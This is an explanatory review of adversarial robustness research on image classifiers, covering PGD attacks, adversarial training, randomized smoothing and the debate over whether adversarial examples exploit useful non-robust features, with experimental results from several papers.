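# What adversarial robustness research produced besides defenses

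## What are adversarial examples, and how are models trained to resist them?

Adversarial robustness is the study of how machine-learning models behave when someone slightly alters their inputs to make them fail. Most of the research concerns neural networks that classify images, and most of it aims to find attacks and then train networks to withstand them. Researchers also learned a good deal about which patterns image classifiers pick up, and they built networks and search procedures that people now use outside security. These by-products all rest on a few ideas from the work on attack and defense.

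### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly and deliberately changed to make a model get it wrong. The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled correctly, and searched for the smallest change that would make it misclassify each one. The search succeeded on every image they tried. In one batch, the network labelled all the altered pictures "ostrich", though a person could hardly tell them from the originals. Researchers still study the phenomenon. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) introduces it with a picture of a panda that a network recognizes until someone adds a change too small to see.

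Write an image as a list $x$ of $m$ pixel values between 0 and 1, and the network's label for it as $f(x)$. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the shortest change $r$ that produces a chosen wrong label $l$:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r\in[0,1]^m.$$

The last condition keeps the result a valid image. Most later work reverses the problem by setting a limit on the size of the change in advance and finding how much an attacker can raise the loss within that limit. The limit is called the perturbation budget, written $\varepsilon$ (epsilon). The loss is the number that training reduces, and it is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability.

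A budget must specify the norm that measures it. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. A common L-infinity budget is 8/255, which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used for its experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small color photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. Ordinary digital images store each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the smallest possible step is 1/255 of the range. Under a budget of 8/255, the attacker can change a value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128, and can also shift every other value in the image by up to 8.

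The L2 norm is the straight-line length of the whole change, calculated by squaring the individual changes, adding them and taking the square root. It lets an attacker concentrate the change in a few places. An L2 budget of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by the full 255, a hundred pixels by 25, or a thousand by 8 (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*). Budgets in the two norms are therefore not directly comparable. A CIFAR-10 image holds 3,072 values (32 by 32 pixels in three colors), and changing all of them by 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 1.74. The other commonly used dataset, ImageNet, has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, so random guessing scores 0.1%.

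The budget also has to be small for the question to make sense. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who can change every pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which no person or machine will classify well.

### The input gradient and projected gradient descent

Random noise is a very poor way to find adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to images from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. People could hardly read the resulting images, but a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Deliberately chosen changes about a sixteenth that size reduced accuracy to zero.

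The deliberate search relies on the input gradient. When engineers train a network, they compute how the loss changes as each weight changes, then adjust the weights to reduce the loss. They can use the same calculation, with the weights held fixed, to find how fast the loss changes as each pixel value changes. These rates make up the input gradient, $\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)$ for weights $\theta$, image $x$ and correct label $y$, which gives the direction in input space in which the loss rises fastest.

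*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why tiny steps in that direction have such a large effect, using a linear model that multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Shifting each of $n$ pixels by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. Each pixel moves by only $\varepsilon$, but the small effects all add up, whereas the effects of random shifts mostly cancel. For 3,072 weights of equal size, the coordinated shift moves the score about 55 times as far as a typical random one, a factor of roughly the square root of 3,072. Real networks are not linear, but many are nearly linear close to a given image. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020), a review of the field, gives the same square-root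 factor for classifiers whose decision boundaries curve little near the data.

The argument suggests a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method: compute the input gradient once and move every pixel by $\varepsilon$ up or down according to its sign. With a budget of 0.25 on MNIST, this made one of Goodfellow and colleagues' networks misclassify 89.4% of the test images. One step is crude, however, because the gradient changes as the image moves. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and looks again after each:

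1. Start at a random point inside the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current point.
3. Move every pixel a small distance $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project: pull any pixel that has left the budget back to its edge.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection and $S$ for the set of allowed perturbations,

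$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big).$$

Take the pixel of value 120 again, with a budget of 8, steps of 2 and a random start at 125. If the loss keeps rising with brightness, the pixel goes to 127, then to 129, which is over the limit, and the projection sets it back to 128. There it stays unless the gradient changes sign. The L2 version follows the gradient itself and, when the total change grows too long, scales it back to length $\varepsilon$. (The name says "descent" although the attacker climbs, since climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.)

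PGD is not guaranteed to find the point with the highest loss within the budget. Mądry and colleagues tested this by running it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended at points far apart from each other but with nearly the same loss, and there were no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. They tested only a few images and acknowledged that an isolated point with higher loss could still exist, but the result made PGD the standard tool.

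### Training against the attack

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average *worst-case* loss small:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution that the labelled images come from, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the trainer solves the outer minimization. In practice, training alternates between the two: for each batch of images, the trainer runs PGD against the current network, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images, keeping the correct labels. Danskin's theorem justifies this method for smooth functions when the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition quite holds for a neural network, so the justification is practical: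 the worst-case loss falls steadily during training.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained a network with seven PGD steps of size 2 and a budget of 8 (on the 0-to-255 scale). It correctly classified 87.3% of unmodified test images and 45.8% after a 20-step PGD attack. The 45.8% is an upper bound on the network's robustness, since a stronger attack could reduce accuracy further. Networks trained only on one-step attacks with large budgets became robust to those attacks but had no resistance to PGD.

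With ordinary training, the same architecture reached 95.2% accuracy on unmodified images, about eight points more than with adversarial training. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that robustness requires some loss of accuracy in one simple artificial classification task, because any classifier with near-perfect ordinary accuracy must fail almost completely under attack. In 2020, researchers still disagreed about whether the same is true of natural images. Adversarial training also takes more computation, because every weight update requires a new attack. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues put the total at up to fifty times that of standard training. A network trained this way is called a *robust model*, and one trained on ordinary data for accuracy alone is called a *standard model*.

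Randomized smoothing reaches robustness by another route: it takes any classifier, feeds it many copies of the input with different Gaussian noise, and outputs the class that comes up most often. Cohen and colleagues proved that no perturbation of L2 length below

$$R=\tfrac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can change that output, where $\sigma$ is the noise level, $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities of the two most frequent classes, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. On ImageNet this gave them a classifier with a guaranteed accuracy of 49% against every perturbation shorter than 0.5. PGD can supply no such guarantee, because an attack that fails proves only that this attack failed.

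### Saliency maps, representations and feature visualization

Attackers start from the input gradient, and so do people trying to explain a network's decisions. The gradient measures how strongly a small change to each pixel affects the loss, so it can be displayed as an image that is brightest where a change matters most. This image is the simplest form of saliency map, which shows the parts of an input that a model's decision depends on.

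The gradient describes only how the network's output changes with the input pixels. To study what happens in between, researchers usually look at the last hidden layer. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) defines the representation $R(x)$ of an image $x$ as the vector of activations in that layer. The network then only applies a linear classifier, so $R(x)$ contains everything about the image that can still affect the label. The distance between two representations measures how similar the images are to the network, which may not match how similar they look to a person.

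To find out what a single coordinate of that vector responds to, one can construct an image that drives it as high as possible:

$$x'=x_0+\arg\max_{\delta} R(x_0+\delta)_i,$$

starting from a photograph or from random noise $x_0$. This is feature visualization. The procedure is again gradient steps on pixels, with a hidden activation in place of the loss and often with no budget at all. On standard models the plain version tends to give images that mean nothing to people, which is why practitioners usually add constraints that favor natural-looking results.

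Interest in what hidden units mean goes back to the paper that named adversarial examples, which covers the subject in its first half, before any attacks. Szegedy and colleagues collected the test images that most strongly activated single units and found that they shared visible traits, such as a particular pen stroke in a digit. Images chosen the same way for random combinations of units shared traits that were just as easy to recognize, which cast doubt on the habit of treating each unit as one feature.

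### Two meanings of "transfer"

Researchers use "transferability" for two unrelated things, one of which is attack transfer, where a perturbation made for one model also works against another. Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial versions of MNIST digits for one small network and gave them to a second, slightly smaller one, which got 20.3% of them wrong. Random noise of greater magnitude caused no errors in the second network. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues found that seven-step PGD perturbations computed on a separately trained copy of their robust network cut the original network's accuracy from 87.3% to 64.2%, while those computed on a standard copy cut it only to 86.0%. One explanation, proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), is that separately trained models learn the same non-robust features, which are patterns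 that predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse.

Transfer learning means reusing a network trained on one task as the starting point for another, with no attacker involved. Typically, someone takes an ImageNet classifier and trains it further on a smaller, more specialized dataset. This saves data and computing, and it works to the extent that the features from the first task are useful for the second.

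### From defense to object of study, 2018 to 2020

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues noted in passing that the weights of their adversarially trained network had become more localized and easier to interpret. This was an early hint that training against attacks changes more than a network's resistance to them, but researchers paid it little attention for some years.

Attitudes began to change around May 2018, when Tsipras and colleagues devoted a section of their paper to the "unexpected benefits" of robustness. They displayed the input gradients of standard and robust models, only scaled and clipped. The standard models' gradients looked like noise, while the robust models' gradients followed edges and shapes in the picture. The researchers also attacked the robust models with perturbations far larger than those used in training, and the altered images came to resemble the wrong class.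 They called these experiments exploratory and credited Ross and Doshi-Velez with a related finding on digits and characters.

In May 2019, Ilyas and colleagues argued that adversarial examples reflect real patterns in the data. In June, Engstrom and colleagues proposed treating robust training as a *prior*, a built-in preference about which features a network should learn. Convolutional layers similarly build in the assumption that an object's position in the picture doesn't matter. On this view, researchers choose the set of perturbations $S$ for its effect on the features, regardless of whether any attacker exists.

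Much of this work came from a single group at MIT, and nearly all of it used adversarial training. In October 2019, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton at Carnegie Mellon found that classifiers made robust by randomized smoothing also have perceptually aligned gradients, meaning gradients that show features people associate with the class (*Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*). The study was modest in scope but useful, because it showed that adversarial training could not be the only cause of these gradients.

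By 2020, robustness research had produced enough outside security for Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues to review its contributions to interpretability, transfer learning and performance on data unlike the training set. They argued that the cycle of attack and defense had kept the community from seeing the methods' other uses, and they asked for benchmarks that would test robust models on those tasks. They were more careful about the claim that robust models see as people do. They wrote that it rested mostly on researchers looking at pictures of gradients and features. As far as they knew, nobody had formally validated it, so they asked for an extensive program of experiments with human subjects to settle it.

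## Do imperceptible perturbations carry real information about the classes?

For several years, most explanations of adversarial examples looked for a defect in the model. Some researchers blamed overfitting, in which a network learns accidents of its limited training sample that an attacker can exploit. Others blamed geometry, since in a space with thousands of dimensions nearly every point can lie close to a decision boundary. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that much of the vulnerability originates in the data. On their account, photographs contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that predict the class, even in photographs the network has never seen. Training for accuracy rewards the use of any predictive pattern and doesn't favor a visible ear over an invisible texture that works equally well. An attacker can therefore fool the network by changing only the faint patterns.

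The two kinds of explanation lead to different predictions, which Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) illustrate with a thought experiment in *Discussion and Author Responses*. If a classifier relies heavily on a quantity unrelated to the class of a new image, an attacker can fool it by slightly changing that quantity. A second classifier trained on the attacked images, labelled with the attacker's target classes, will learn to rely on the same useless quantity and fail on ordinary test images. If the attacker's perturbations instead change patterns that predict the class, the second classifier should do well on those test images.

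### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The formal definitions assume two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. Ilyas and colleagues rescale each feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data, so that its strength does not depend on its units.

A feature is *$\rho$-useful*, for a positive number $\rho$, if

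$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}[\,y\cdot f(x)\,]\ge\rho.$$

The feature tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. The average reaches its maximum of 1 only if the feature equals the label. If the average is negative, $-f$ is useful.

A feature is *$\gamma$-robustly useful*, for a positive number $\gamma$, if it keeps some of that correlation after an attacker has done the worst possible thing to every image. With $S$ again standing for the set of allowed perturbations,

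$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in S}\,y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma.$$

A *useful, non-robust feature* is $\rho$-useful for some $\rho$ clearly above zero, but is not $\gamma$-robustly useful for any $\gamma\ge 0$. The average in the second formula is then negative, which means an attacker can make the feature point to the wrong class on average.

Both definitions depend on the budget, so a feature that is robust against changes of length 0.1 may be non-robust against changes of length 0.5. Human perception affects either definition only when somebody chooses $S$ to contain changes too small for people to see. For this reason, Ilyas and colleagues describe adversarial vulnerability as a human-centered phenomenon.

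"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" models a classifier as a weighted sum of features, with the sign of the sum giving the predicted class. The ordinary training loss depends only on how well the sum correlates with the label, so training treats robust and non-robust features alike. Adversarial training computes the loss after the attack, so a feature that an attacker can reverse raises the loss.

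### Taking non-robust features out of the data

If the data are responsible, changing the data should change how vulnerable the resulting network is, even if the training procedure stays the same. Ilyas and colleagues therefore built a "robustified" version of the CIFAR-10 training set:

1. Train a robust ResNet-50, a common image-classifying architecture, by adversarial training with an L2 budget of 0.5.
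2. Take a training image $x$ with its label $y$, and pick a second training image $x_0$ at random.
3. Starting from $x_0$, change the pixels by gradient descent, for 1,000 steps, so that the robust model's representation of the result comes as close as possible to its representation of $x$: $\min_{x_r}\|R(x_r)-R(x)\|_2$.
4. Save the result $x_r$ with the label $y$, and repeat for every training image.
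5. Train a new network on the saved images in the ordinary way.

The features that the robust model ignores come from the random starting image $x_0$. Because $x_0$ is chosen independently of the label $y$, these features carry no information about $y$ on average. The method assumes that the descent in step 3 leaves them mostly unchanged.

As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure with a standard model in step 1. The table gives accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test images, first unmodified and then under attack.

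| Training | Unmodified | L2 budget 0.25 | L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard, robustified images | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Standard, control images | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The new network in the third row saw no attacks during its own training, yet it classified nearly half the test images correctly under attacks at the smaller budget. Rebuilding images from a representation cannot explain this robustness, because the control images were rebuilt the same way and training on them produced none. Stronger tests, using up to 2,500 steps of PGD and a second type of attack, lowered accuracy by no more than two points.

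Training on the robustified set still gives much less protection than adversarial training, especially at the larger budget. To explain part of the gap, Ilyas and colleagues attacked the new network on three kinds of image, with a budget of 0.25. It classified 77.3% correctly among the robustified images it had trained on, 62.5% among unseen robustified images, and 48.3% among ordinary test images. Some of the loss is therefore the usual drop from training to test data, and some comes from the difference between robustified and natural images.

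In this experiment, the networks trained on robustified images had the usual architecture, optimizer and number of parameters. Engstrom and colleagues point out in their reply to commentators that none of these can therefore be enough to cause vulnerability regardless of the data. They add that the data need not be the only cause, since a network may need a particular architecture to pick up a given non-robust feature.

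The control set's images mostly resemble the random starting picture $x_0$, so their labels look wrong to a person. A network trained on them still classified 87.7% of ordinary test images correctly. Networks with other architectures showed the same pattern on both sets, so the images probably do not merely encode the first model's weights.

### Learning from images that look mislabelled

The second pair of datasets tests the idea directly, by keeping the original pictures and changing them only within a small budget:

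1. Train a standard model on the original training set.
2. For each image $x$ with label $y$, choose a target class $t$. In the *random* set, $t$ comes from a uniform draw over the classes. In the *deterministic* set, $t$ is always the next class in the list, so every dog becomes a "frog" and every truck an "airplane".
3. Run 100 steps of PGD to make the standard model assign $x$ to class $t$, within an L2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10.
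4. Save the perturbed image with the label $t$.
5. Train a new network on these images alone, then test it on unmodified test images with their correct labels.

A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, alters each color value by a little over 2 on the 0-to-255 scale. To a person, the new training set looks like ordinary pictures with wrong labels. Ilyas and colleagues ran the same test on Restricted ImageNet, which groups part of ImageNet into nine broad classes such as dogs, birds and insects, and allowed changes of L2 length up to 3.

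| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Deterministic targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The networks learned to recognize dogs from pictures that mostly looked like something else to a person, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs of dogs.

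Restricted ImageNet draws on roughly 200 ImageNet classes, 118 of which are dog breeds. With equal numbers of test images per ImageNet class, a rule that always answered "dog" would score about 58%. A model wouldn't learn this rule from either relabelled set, because the random targets are evenly spread and the deterministic set gives the dogs another label. Even so, the CIFAR-10 result is easier to interpret because its ten classes are equal in size.

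A further check used CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers later assembled from new photographs. The network trained on random targets scored 55% on it, and the one trained on deterministic targets scored 44%, about the same as on the original test set. Overfitting to one much-used test set therefore does not explain the result.

### Why the deterministic set is stronger evidence

The deterministic set gives lower accuracy but stronger evidence, because the random-target set is open to robust-feature leakage. With random targets, robust features start out unrelated to the new labels, but the attack may push them slightly toward the target, and a new network might learn from the small correlation this creates. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with a robust feature that equals 1 for cats and $-1$ for dogs, and an attack that can shift it by 0.1. After the attack, the feature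 equals 0.9 for cats relabelled "dog" and $-0.9$ for dogs relabelled "cat", so it is slightly correlated with the new labels.

Under deterministic targets, leakage cannot help in this way. If every cat is relabelled "dog" and every dog "cat", the feature is still 0.9 on images labelled "dog" and $-0.9$ on those labelled "cat", so a network that relies on it will get ordinary test images wrong. In the ten-class version, a network that learns the visible content will classify every dog as a frog. To score well on the original test set, a network has to follow non-robust features even though the robust ones indicate a different class.

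To compare the influence of each kind of feature, the researchers graded the CIFAR-10 network a second time, with every correct answer shifted to the next class. It matched the original labels on 43.7% of the test images and the shifted labels on 16.2%. They then rebuilt the deterministic set with a robust model instead of the standard one, so that the perturbations would contain few predictive non-robust features. A network trained on this set showed the reverse pattern, matching the original labels on 5.8% of images and the shifted labels on 65.5%. Training on the robust version of the random set still gave 25.2% accuracy, well above chance, which suggests that leakage is a concern for that design.

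The deterministic result also addresses a gap in the formal definition. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) shows that mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one produces a feature that the definition counts as useful and non-robust. All of its predictive power comes from the robust part, so it is hardly the kind of feature the theory is about. If the networks had learned only such mixtures, the perturbations would have flipped the useless part and left the predictive part attached to the wrong label, so training on the deterministic set would have taught nothing of value. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their experiments support a stronger claim than their definition expresses. Goh considers it an open problem to find a definition that separates these mixtures from fragile features that are predictive in themselves.

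*Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021), a study of how perturbed images can corrupt someone else's training data, reports an even odder result. The researchers removed all the cat pictures from a perturbed training set, and a network trained on the rest still recognized ordinary cats at test time. It failed on frogs, the class toward which the missing cat pictures had been perturbed. It tended to call them trucks because the attack had perturbed the frog pictures toward "truck". The network had learned about cats from perturbations alone. It had also learned what frogs visibly look like but attached the wrong name to them, so it was using both kinds of feature.

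None of this shows that every adversarial example exploits a useful feature. Engstrom and colleagues say they do not claim this, and other researchers have constructed perturbations from which a new network learns nothing.

### A test of attack transfer

If attacks made for one network fool others because separately trained networks share non-robust features, then an architecture that learns well from one model's perturbations should also be easy to fool with them.

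Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five image-classification architectures: VGG-16, Inception-v3, ResNet-18, DenseNet and ResNet-50. They first trained each on the deterministic CIFAR-10 set made with a ResNet-50 and measured its accuracy on the original test images. Then they trained each on ordinary data and measured how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled it. Architectures with higher accuracy in the first test were fooled more often in the second. The same held when an attack counted as successful only if the network predicted the wrong class the attacker had chosen.

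The correlation is thin evidence because it rests on only five architectures, one of which is the source model's own. It still adds something to the accuracy figures. If attacks transferred because of some shared mechanical weakness, there would be no obvious reason for them to transfer better to architectures that can learn more about real photographs from the perturbations.

### The two-Gaussian model

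Nobody can list all the features in a photograph, so the researchers also studied a problem where the features are the input's coordinates. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input $x$ follows a normal distribution with mean $y\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The learner estimates $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ by maximum likelihood and predicts the sign of $x^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. When the coordinates vary independently, the weight of each coordinate is its mean divided by its variance. A coordinate that barely differs between the two classes can therefore get a very large weight if its variance is much smaller than that difference.

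As an invented example, let two classes have means $(1, 0.2)$ and $(-1, -0.2)$, with standard deviations of 1 on the first coordinate and 0.1 on the second. The gap between the means is five times wider on the first coordinate, but a classifier using only that coordinate gets 84.1% of points right, compared with 97.7% using only the second. An attacker with an L2 budget of 0.4 can move a point by the full gap between the means on the second coordinate.

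For features that are linear in the input, Goh derives a simple formula for what remains after an attack:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}y f(x+\delta)\Big]=\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]-\varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}.$$

Here $a$ is the vector of weights, $\|a\|_*$ is its ordinary length when the budget uses the L2 norm, and $\|a\|_\Sigma$ rescales the feature to variance 1. In the illustration, the first coordinate is robust because its usefulness only falls from 0.71 to 0.42 under attack. The second coordinate is more useful, at 0.89, but it is non-robust because the attack changes its usefulness to $-0.89$.

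A classifier with weights $w$ has an accuracy under attack of

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w^\top\mu-\varepsilon\|w\|_2}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Dividing each coordinate's mean by its variance gives the most accurate weights, $1/1=1$ and $0.2/0.01=20$, so $w=(1, 20)$. They give $w^\top\mu=5$ and a standard deviation of about 2.24, so ordinary accuracy is $\Phi(2.24)$, or 98.7%. The attack subtracts $0.4\times 20.02$, or about 8, from the numerator and brings accuracy down to 8.9%. The table compares these weights with three alternatives. Its last column gives the cosine between the input gradient, which for a linear rule points along $w$, and the vector joining the class means. A cosine of 1 means that the two directions coincide.

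| Weights | Accuracy | Accuracy, L2 budget 0.4 | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 20)$: most accurate without attack | 98.7% | 8.9% | 0.24 |
| $(1, 0)$: first coordinate only | 84.1% | 72.6% | 0.98 |
| $(1, 1.2)$: robust maximum likelihood | 89.1% | 72.9% | 0.78 |
| $(1, 0.57)$: most accurate under attack | 86.7% | 74.3% | 0.95 |

Dropping the second coordinate altogether simplifies the problem and makes the trade-off easy to see. The robust optimum instead keeps a small weight on that coordinate and does slightly better both with and without an attack.

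Ilyas and colleagues prove three theorems about the general model. The first calculates how much an attack raises the loss of the ordinary solution when the attacker pays a penalty $C$ on the size of the change instead of facing a fixed limit. In $d$ dimensions, the increase is

$$\mathrm{tr}\Big[\big(I+(C\,\Sigma-I)^{-1}\big)^2\Big]-d.$$

For a given total variance, this increase is smallest when every coordinate has the same variance. In the illustration, with $C=200$, the increase is 3.01, and splitting the same total variance equally would reduce it to 0.04. This is because the attacker measures a change by its ordinary length, while the classifier's output in effect depends on its length in standard deviations. A step of 0.4 is less than half a standard deviation along the first coordinate but four standard deviations along the second.

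The second theorem describes what a learner finds when it maximizes the likelihood under attack. The estimated means stay correct, but the estimated covariance becomes

$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac12\Sigma+\tfrac1\lambda I+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma+\tfrac14\Sigma^2},$$

where $\lambda$ falls as the budget grows. With no attacker, $1/\lambda$ is zero and the formula returns the true covariance. With a budget of 0.4, the illustration's variances of 1 and 0.01 become 1.33 and 0.22. The learner treats the precise coordinate as if it were far noisier than it is, and the ratio of the two weights drops from 20 to 1.2. The proof uses a slightly relaxed attack, whose budget holds on average over the data and not for every point. The two versions converge in high dimensions, so in two dimensions the figures are approximate.

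This is the mathematical basis for treating robust training as a prior. The budget sets how far the learner's measure of distance should move from the one inferred from the data toward the attacker's. In this model the move reduces accuracy, but Ilyas and colleagues also construct a similar problem in which one boundary is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, and only robust training finds it.

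The third theorem shows that robust training improves the worst-case cosine between the input gradient and the vector between the class means, the cosine reported in the table. The worst case is taken over directions of that vector and equals $2\sqrt\kappa/(1+\kappa)$, where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest learned variance to the smallest. In the illustration, $\kappa$ falls from 100 to about 6, and the worst-case cosine rises from 0.20 to 0.70. The theorem guarantees improvement only in this worst case, and with more than two coordinates the alignment may not improve for every pair of means. The result may help explain why robust deep networks have more readable gradients, but their behavior needs separate evidence.

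Results on Gaussian data can also be misleading. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) describes a simple two-class problem in which training against an arbitrarily strong attacker, who in effect mislabels almost all the data, can still produce perfect test accuracy. This does not happen on CIFAR-10. The two-Gaussian model is best treated as an exact account of one mechanism. The evidence that this mechanism operates in photographs comes from the relabelled datasets.

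### Replication on biomedical images

Results on small photographs of animals and vehicles might not hold for other kinds of images. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random-target experiment on five medical datasets from MedMNIST. For each dataset, they trained a standard network and took the training images it classified correctly. They perturbed each image toward a random target class, within an L-infinity distance of 4/255, and trained a new network on the perturbed images labelled with their target classes. They report balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each class so that common diagnoses don't dominate.

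The new networks performed well above chance on the original test images in all five datasets. Accuracy was 59.24% on PathMNIST, which contains microscope images of tissue, compared with 11% for guessing. On PneumoniaMNIST, a two-class set of chest X-rays, it was 81.62%, compared with 50% for guessing. The general pattern was the same with a budget of 8/255.

Random targets do not rule out leakage, and Mouton and colleagues did not run the deterministic version. PneumoniaMNIST may be an exception. It has only two classes, so if the random draw excluded the true class, every label flipped and the test was in effect deterministic.

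They also asked what networks lose when training discourages non-robust features. Their adversarially trained models had the following balanced accuracies on unmodified images and under AutoAttack (a standard combination of several strong attacks) with a perturbation budget of 4/255.

| Dataset | Type of image | Unmodified | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | Tissue under a microscope | 76.08% | 57.45% |
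| PneumoniaMNIST | Chest X-ray | 83.68% | 73.85% |
| OctMNIST | Retinal scan | 72.60% | 59.00% |
| OrganSMNIST | CT slice | 73.71% | 67.88% |
| BreastMNIST | Ultrasound | 74.75% | 64.79% |

Standard models scored almost zero under the same attack. On unmodified images, they scored 88.55% on PathMNIST and 82.90% on OctMNIST, and the robust models scored between 2 and 12 points lower across the five datasets.

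The ranking of the models changed when Mouton and colleagues degraded the test images with noise, blur, altered contrast and compression. On PathMNIST, the standard model's accuracy dropped to 24.89%, while the robust model kept 45.78%. On OctMNIST, the figures were 27.72% and 60.90%. The robust model came out ahead on every dataset except PneumoniaMNIST. The networks trained on perturbations alone declined about as steeply as the standard models, which is consistent with both depending on the same fragile patterns.

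These patterns do carry information about the classes, but much of it is usable only when new images closely resemble the training images. They may no longer do so after a hospital replaces a scanner, although the study did not test such a case. It used artificial corruptions, 32-by-32-pixel images and a single convolutional architecture. Mouton and colleagues expect similar results with vision transformers and at higher resolution, but have not tested this.

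## How much of adversarial vulnerability do non-robust features explain?

In their abstract, Ilyas and colleagues write that adversarial examples "can be directly attributed to the presence of non-robust features". Read literally, that covers every adversarial example, but their relabelled datasets support the weaker claim that ordinary attacks often work by changing patterns that predict the class. Some attacks might instead exploit a "bug", an accident of one network's weights that has nothing to do with the classes. Better training could in principle remove bugs, but training for accuracy will always favour patterns that predict the label, even non-robust ones.

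### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

In August 2019, the online journal *Distill* published six invited comments on the theory, with replies. Two commenters who had doubted the results each reproduced them with their own version of the relabelling experiments. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports no failed replications, so the disagreement was about what the results meant.

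Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, set out to construct adversarial examples that fool one network and no other. The method needs the network under attack, $f$, and ten more networks $f_1,\dots,f_{10}$ with the same architecture, each trained from different random starting weights. For an image with correct label $y$ and target class $t$, the attack runs PGD to reduce

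$$L(f,x,t)+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x,y).$$

The first term falls as $f$'s prediction moves toward the target class. The second stays low only if the other ten networks keep giving the correct label, so the attack has to find changes that work on $f$ alone.

Nakkiran then tested the examples on a network that was not among the ten. He also used them to repeat the deterministic relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10. The last two columns of the table show how often the resulting network's predictions on ordinary test images matched the correct labels and the shifted ones. The perturbation budgets were 8/255 in the L-infinity norm and 2.5 in the L2 norm.

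| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a new network | Correct labels | Shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L-infinity | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Non-transferring, L-infinity | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Non-transferring, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The non-transferring examples fooled the attacked network nearly every time, yet a network trained on them learned only to associate the visible content with the wrong labels. This shows that such bugs exist in a realistic setting. It is less clear that the perturbations contain no features at all. The second term of the loss rewards any change that makes the other networks more confident in the correct label, so the attack may add non-robust features of the original class while avoiding those of the target class.

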